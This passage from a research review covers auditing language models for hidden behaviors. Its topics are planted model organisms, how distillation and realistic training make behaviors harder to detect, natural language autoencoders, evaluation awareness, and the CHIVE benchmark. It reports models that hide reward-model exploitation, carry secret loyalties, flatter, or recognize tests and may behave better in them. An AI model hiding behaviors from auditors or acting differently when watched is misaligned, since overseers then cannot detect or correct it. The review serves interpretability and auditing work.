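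The largest drop came from distillation, which trains a fresh model on another model's answers to prompts. Szablewski and colleagues distilled models that had a planted habit. Using activation oracles, an investigator who didn't know the habit identified it 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training texts leaves a recognizable trace that distilled models don't inherit. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

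They also tried to imitate how a habit might arise in practice by working it into the preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) that the model's developers had used in its ordinary training. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable way to make the habit hard to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit substantially harder to find in two and easier in two, and changed little in the other four.

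The tools usually worked better when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the planted behavior, but someone auditing a new commercial model may have no such version. These results come from small models with trivial behaviors, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. They do show that a tool's score on behaviors planted one way can't be assumed to hold for behaviors planted in other ways.

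### Checking the test models

It is unfair to fault a tool for missing a behavior that the model hardly shows. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against two preregistered criteria. The model had to show the behavior more than 50% of the time on prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase over the original model's rate had to be above 20 percentage points.

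Seven of the 13 models passed. Those that failed included the models with planted flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty to Russia. The second criterion matters because the original model may already behave similarly. If it flatters users in 80% of its answers and the altered version does so in 90%, an investigator who reports flattery is right but has found a behavior that the planting barely changed.

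Kane and colleagues screened the smaller versions, based on Qwen3-14B, while the success rates above come from Llama 3.3 70B, so their finding doesn't show that nearly half of the main AuditBench results are invalid. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that each of their Llama models showed its behavior more than the original model did, which is a weaker requirement than the one Kane and colleagues used.

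Kane and colleagues tested their own method on the seven models. The method is to train a small share of a model's adjustable weights on examples resembling a suspected behavior, on the theory that a model that already has the behavior will learn it more easily. The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen model, most clearly when they trained 10% to 20% of those weights. However, they had tried it only on models that showed their behavior clearly, and an investigator needs to suspect the behavior to write the examples.

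Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that showing the behavior is not enough. ("Model organism" is the field's term for a model with a planted behavior, borrowed from biology.) They propose three criteria:

- The model shows the behavior when the trigger is present and not otherwise.
- It keeps the original model's knowledge and conversational ability.
- Its written reasoning and activations look natural, without obvious traces of the planting.

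For the last criterion, they have a language model try to tell the altered model's reasoning from the original's. If it is right about half the time, it cannot tell the two apart. They also check whether the average change in activations on ordinary text reveals the behavior.

They reviewed 11 earlier projects and say that three, including AuditBench and the 2025 auditing game, measured only how often the model showed its behavior. That is slightly harsh on AuditBench, since Sheshadri and colleagues also report checking for unintended behaviors and for damage to the model's ability to follow instructions.

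When Wang and colleagues reanalyzed 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, they found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their ability. Its success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. One might have expected it to work better on damaged models, because clumsy training leaves more traces. In new models with planted medical biases, the relationship between ability and detection depended on the bias. For a racial bias, a related tool revealed more in models with better medical accuracy, while for a gender bias, it revealed less in models with better conversational ability.

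So making a test model more realistic doesn't always make it harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show what causes a tool to succeed. They also warn that developers could optimize test models for the paper's criteria without making them more realistic.

They suggest one simple repair, which is to move the altered weights partway back toward the original ones:

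W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_altered

In a model biased by patients' age, keeping 80% of the change (q = 0.8) left the bias about as strong as before. The bias fell below the researchers' threshold only when they kept 60% or less. Moving back toward the original model also restored medical accuracy and made the model's reasoning look more natural.

### What success implies about natural behaviors

A success on a planted behavior shows that a tool can reveal that kind of behavior when researchers plant it in that way. The success rate does not estimate the chance of finding a behavior that arose naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their training targeted each behavior narrowly and explicitly, which may make it easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. Szablewski and colleagues' results support this concern, since the models they trained to imitate ordinary training were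 often harder to interpret.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in their small networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models. That follows only if the small networks are easier in every way that matters for the method, and the small gradients in these networks suggest that they sometimes aren't. Failure is the strongest evidence against a tool when the model clearly shows the planted behavior and the tool also fails on versions of the model trained in other ways.

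The investigator's success rate on AuditBench also doesn't show how often it would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none, because all 56 models have one and the investigator gets ten guesses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a particular hidden behavior, and a tool detects it in 58% of those but also reports it in 20% of the rest. It will flag 29 models correctly and 190 wrongly, so about 13% of its reports will be true. The 20% is invented, and an auditor would need to know the real false alarm rate before acting on a report.

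Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many kinds of planted model, including distilled ones, and matching the models on how strongly they show the behavior. A tool that passed would deserve more trust on an ordinary model than one that had succeeded with a single training method. It would still need testing on behaviors that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues tried their method on two such behaviors with encouraging results, but they have not established how often it misses a behavior or reports one that isn't there.

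## Explanations of activations and circuits written by language models

GPT-4 labeled neurons by reading the texts that activated them. Newer methods give a language model the activation itself and have it write a description in ordinary English. To do this, a researcher replaces one token's embedding with an activation from the model under study. Researchers call a model used this way a verbalizer.

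An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about a model's activations. Researchers train it on questions they can already answer. For example, they might instruct a chat model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer a question about what the chat model is doing. They hope it will also answer correctly when nobody knows the answer.

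The wording of a question can give the oracle a hint. If a researcher asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can answer "yes" from the question alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by as much as 10%. On a prompt about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. The researchers used a basic training recipe, which probably made both problems worse.

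### A description and a reconstruction

The same researchers, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, AV, turns an activation h into a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor, AR, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both models to minimize the average of

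‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training rewards those from which the reconstructor can most closely reproduce the activation. The researchers measure reconstruction accuracy by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is also used for sparse autoencoders. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

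This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They also penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from this style. The descriptions therefore look like explanations partly because the researchers trained the verbalizer to write that way.

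The two models could still have developed a private code within normal-looking English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Editing the description

An NLA also offers a simple way to design an intervention. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They took the difference Δ between the two results and added it to the model's activation:

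h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. If h has length 10 and α is 0.5, the change has length 5, whatever the length of Δ.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer.

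The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, although it always gave an odd one without the formula. Descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula mentioned that even numbers were rewarded. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at that one token, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random vector had a smaller effect.

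This is better evidence that the description captured something relevant, because the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the behavior depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the model may have responded to the added vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. If so, the experiment shows that the activation can affect the choice, but not that it represents a belief about the reward. The earlier experiments on editing facts had the same limitation, because changing an activation can affect the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

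### Evidence from audits

Anthropic used NLAs while testing its models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt entirely in English. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

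Here the hypothesis came from the NLA's description and the training data confirmed it, so nobody had to trust the description. But researchers might have thought of the hypothesis without the NLA. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described this behavior and three others from the NLA study to two older Claude models, without giving the causes. For every behavior, each model named the reported cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who described the behaviors knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the harder part of an investigation may be finding out which of several plausible guesses is right.

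Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness by this measure on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behavior, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the destructive-behavior test, the model never mentioned being tested.

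The measure also changed as expected when the researchers intervened. It never rose when they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations toward or away from evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that encoded only that a prompt looks artificial would change the same way. Their objection seems right. The difference matters because a model can represent that a question is formatted like an exam without behaving any differently.

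The percentages are also hard to interpret. If one description in 1,000 referred to testing by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of responses wrongly counted as aware would be

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%

The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit statement about being tested did not mention testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

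They then tried NLAs on the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. Anthropic reports that an AI agent with an NLA but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA's training text did not include the documents that had planted the behavior, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it had the relevant knowledge in its weights.

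This advantage is real but limited. NLAs did not help agents find significantly more of the model's individual habits. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, search alone worked well and an NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, because explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

### False statements

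The descriptions often contain false statements about the input text. For the couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the descriptions' statements about the text and check them against it. Broad statements about the topic were true more often than specific ones, and many of the false statements were still related to the topic. For instance, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

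A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore look for themes that repeat across descriptions and try to confirm anything important by other means. They acknowledge that they have tested this approach only on statements about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input, unlike statements about the model's reasoning.

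The share of false statements stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, whereas one would expect it to fall if training favored true statements. Deleting a single true statement from a description increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

### Can a false description give a good reconstruction?

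Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing an activation well from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. In their example, a description might state that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, the reconstruction will be equally good with or without the statement about softening bad news. A description that included a false statement about the model's purpose would score just as well, as long as the reconstructor still produced the same activation.

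In the deletion experiment, removing a false statement related to the text harmed reconstruction more than removing an unrelated false one. They consider this consistent with the reconstructor benefiting from anything that points it toward the right region. The experiment tested only statements about the input, so it provides no evidence that reconstruction favors true statements about reasoning.

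The argument is convincing, but it only shows what could happen, not how often descriptions are wrong about a model's reasoning. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured whether better reconstruction makes the descriptions more useful, which is a related question. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and tested them throughout training.

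All the scores rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 rounds, reconstruction kept improving, but some of the other scores fell. The descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written, and less likely to mention a plausible method for a math problem the model was solving without written steps. The researchers suggest that as training continues, information that helps reconstruction may replace information an auditor would want. On other tests, such as finding a secret word a model had learned to hide, the scores kept improving for most of training.

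Their clearest evidence that an activation can be reconstructed without an explanation comes from a control, a reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that received the activations at those 12 tokens. That NLA also tended to copy the text. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 tokens in a row on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Quoting the input identifies an activation accurately but gives no new information to a reader who already has the input.

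Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true statements. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Adding the reward only briefly at the end made the statements about the text substantially more accurate, with little increase in vagueness. But the grader compared statements only with the text and its likely continuations, and was told not to reward or penalize statements about the model's inner state. The improvement therefore doesn't extend to statements about the inner state, which are the ones that worried Šekrst and Geld.

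### Does the verbalizer need the activation?

A correct description may also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than from the model being explained. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may recover the input from the activation and then answer as it would if given the input directly. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two earlier methods. Patchscopes puts an activation into a model that has had no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, much like an activation oracle.

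The questions in the existing benchmarks were about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same kind of model the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline averaged 64%, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With a Ministral model, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has found anything in the activations beyond what a model can infer from the input text.

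They then trained a model on facts that the verbalizer could not know, such as the favorite foods and sports of invented people. When the names and the answers were both made up, Patchscopes and LIT scored zero on every question. When the researchers instead taught these facts to the verbalizer but not to the model under study, the verbalizer answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. The zeros are also inconclusive, because the activations may have contained little of this information. In a related experiment, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

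Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and Bazzani and Mossing found a case in which NLA descriptions do help. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself, under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen's activations contained but that Qwen did not report when asked. That information was also in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, got much better results from the text alone.

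### CHIVE: predicting the effect of an edit

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to create such tests from behavior that nobody had planted. It works in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
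2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviors that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that can detect the behavior in a single response.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to look for the cause. Each time, the system collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the same question about each of them.
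4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained some code that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number is at least 0 and less than 1. The call randomNum(10, 2) multiplies it by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The calculation was the same, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently misled Gemma.

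The system turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs. A claim counts as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard claims that fall in between. The gap is sensible because, with 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The table shows how the rule applies to four edits in the randomNum case.

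| Edit | Rate of the mistake | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% | False |

The false claims are not easy to dismiss, because each comes from an edit the agent thought worth trying. The labels come only from the measured rates, so they don't depend on whether the agent's explanation is right. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, results they could not reproduce, and edits that changed more than one thing. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

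### No improvement over reading the transcript

In the test, another language model receives the transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also use one interpretability tool up to five times. The score is the AUC, which is the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
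|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three models, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result held for claims about Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer consultations, and without the filters on claims. The researchers had good reason to hope the tools would help, because Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and the other three had worked on NLAs.

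The interpretability tools did change Opus's predictions. When a user asked about streaming without naming a channel, Gemma filled in "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. It had copied the name from the transcript, where "xqc" was the default value for a different tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned listing famous streamers, which led Opus to conclude wrongly that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, the descriptions correctly suggested that Gemma was repeating a memorized association.

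On the whole, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gain roughly offset the loss.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and the feature that the edit would change, but rarely said that one caused the other. They stated the causal link for only three of 479 sampled true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

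This may explain why the same tools do better on planted behaviors. Planting a behavior often leaves a trace unrelated to the prompt, such as a reference to reward models in a conversation about recipes, and an investigator only has to notice it. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt, so a description that mentions parameter names is accurate but doesn't show whether the names matter.

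CHIVE tests whether a tool's output is useful for predicting behavior, and a description could be true of an activation without being useful in this way. Karvonen and colleagues also state several limits:

- Anyone who can run the model can simply try the edit, so the test stands in for harder cases in which no such check exists.
- It covers only behaviors whose causes a clear edit can reveal.
- It excludes steering and activation patching, because these come close to running the experiment whose result the tool is supposed to predict.
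- Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.
- All three tools read activations, and a method that examines weights or circuits might do better.

### Models that explain their own behavior

Language models can also explain their own answers in words, without access to activations. CHIVE shows that these explanations can be misleading. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which it described in its written reasoning as a big hit. The show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

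Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve such explanations by training on CHIVE's results. They trained models to predict whether an edit would change the models' own answers, and the models became much better at this, about as good as Opus 4.8 was when working from the transcript. But the improvement doesn't seem to come from special access to their own workings. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on the same data about Qwen, the Llama model predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. Qwen also matched the Llama model at predicting the Llama model's behavior when both were trained on data about the Llama model.

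Training models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, since those models had more to gain from any hint. But they made stronger models' predictions worse, because those models already did well from the transcript and the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Agents that explain circuits

Researchers also use language models as agents that run experiments on a circuit and write an account of what each part does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay et al.) shows why it can be misleading to score these accounts by how well they agree with explanations published by human experts.

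The published explanation may be wrong, in which case an agent that repeated the mistake would score higher than one that correctly reported what the component does.

An agent may also have memorized the published explanation, as GPT-5 has for the indirect-object circuit, and so give the right answer whatever its experiments showed. Even an agent that has never seen a circuit might guess the roles of its attention heads, because the same few kinds of head appear in many published circuits.

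Haklay and colleagues propose measuring whether components that supposedly have the same function are interchangeable within the model. If an agent puts two heads in the same group, exchanging them should do little damage, and less than exchanging heads from different groups. The measure doesn't use the published explanation, so neither a mistake in the literature nor the agent's memory of the literature can change the result.

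Such a measure would test the grouping more directly than the descriptions. If an agent correctly grouped the name movers of the indirect-object circuit but described them all as previous-token heads, the heads would still be interchangeable. Detecting that mistake would require testing the description itself, such as by checking which tokens the heads attend to on new sentences.
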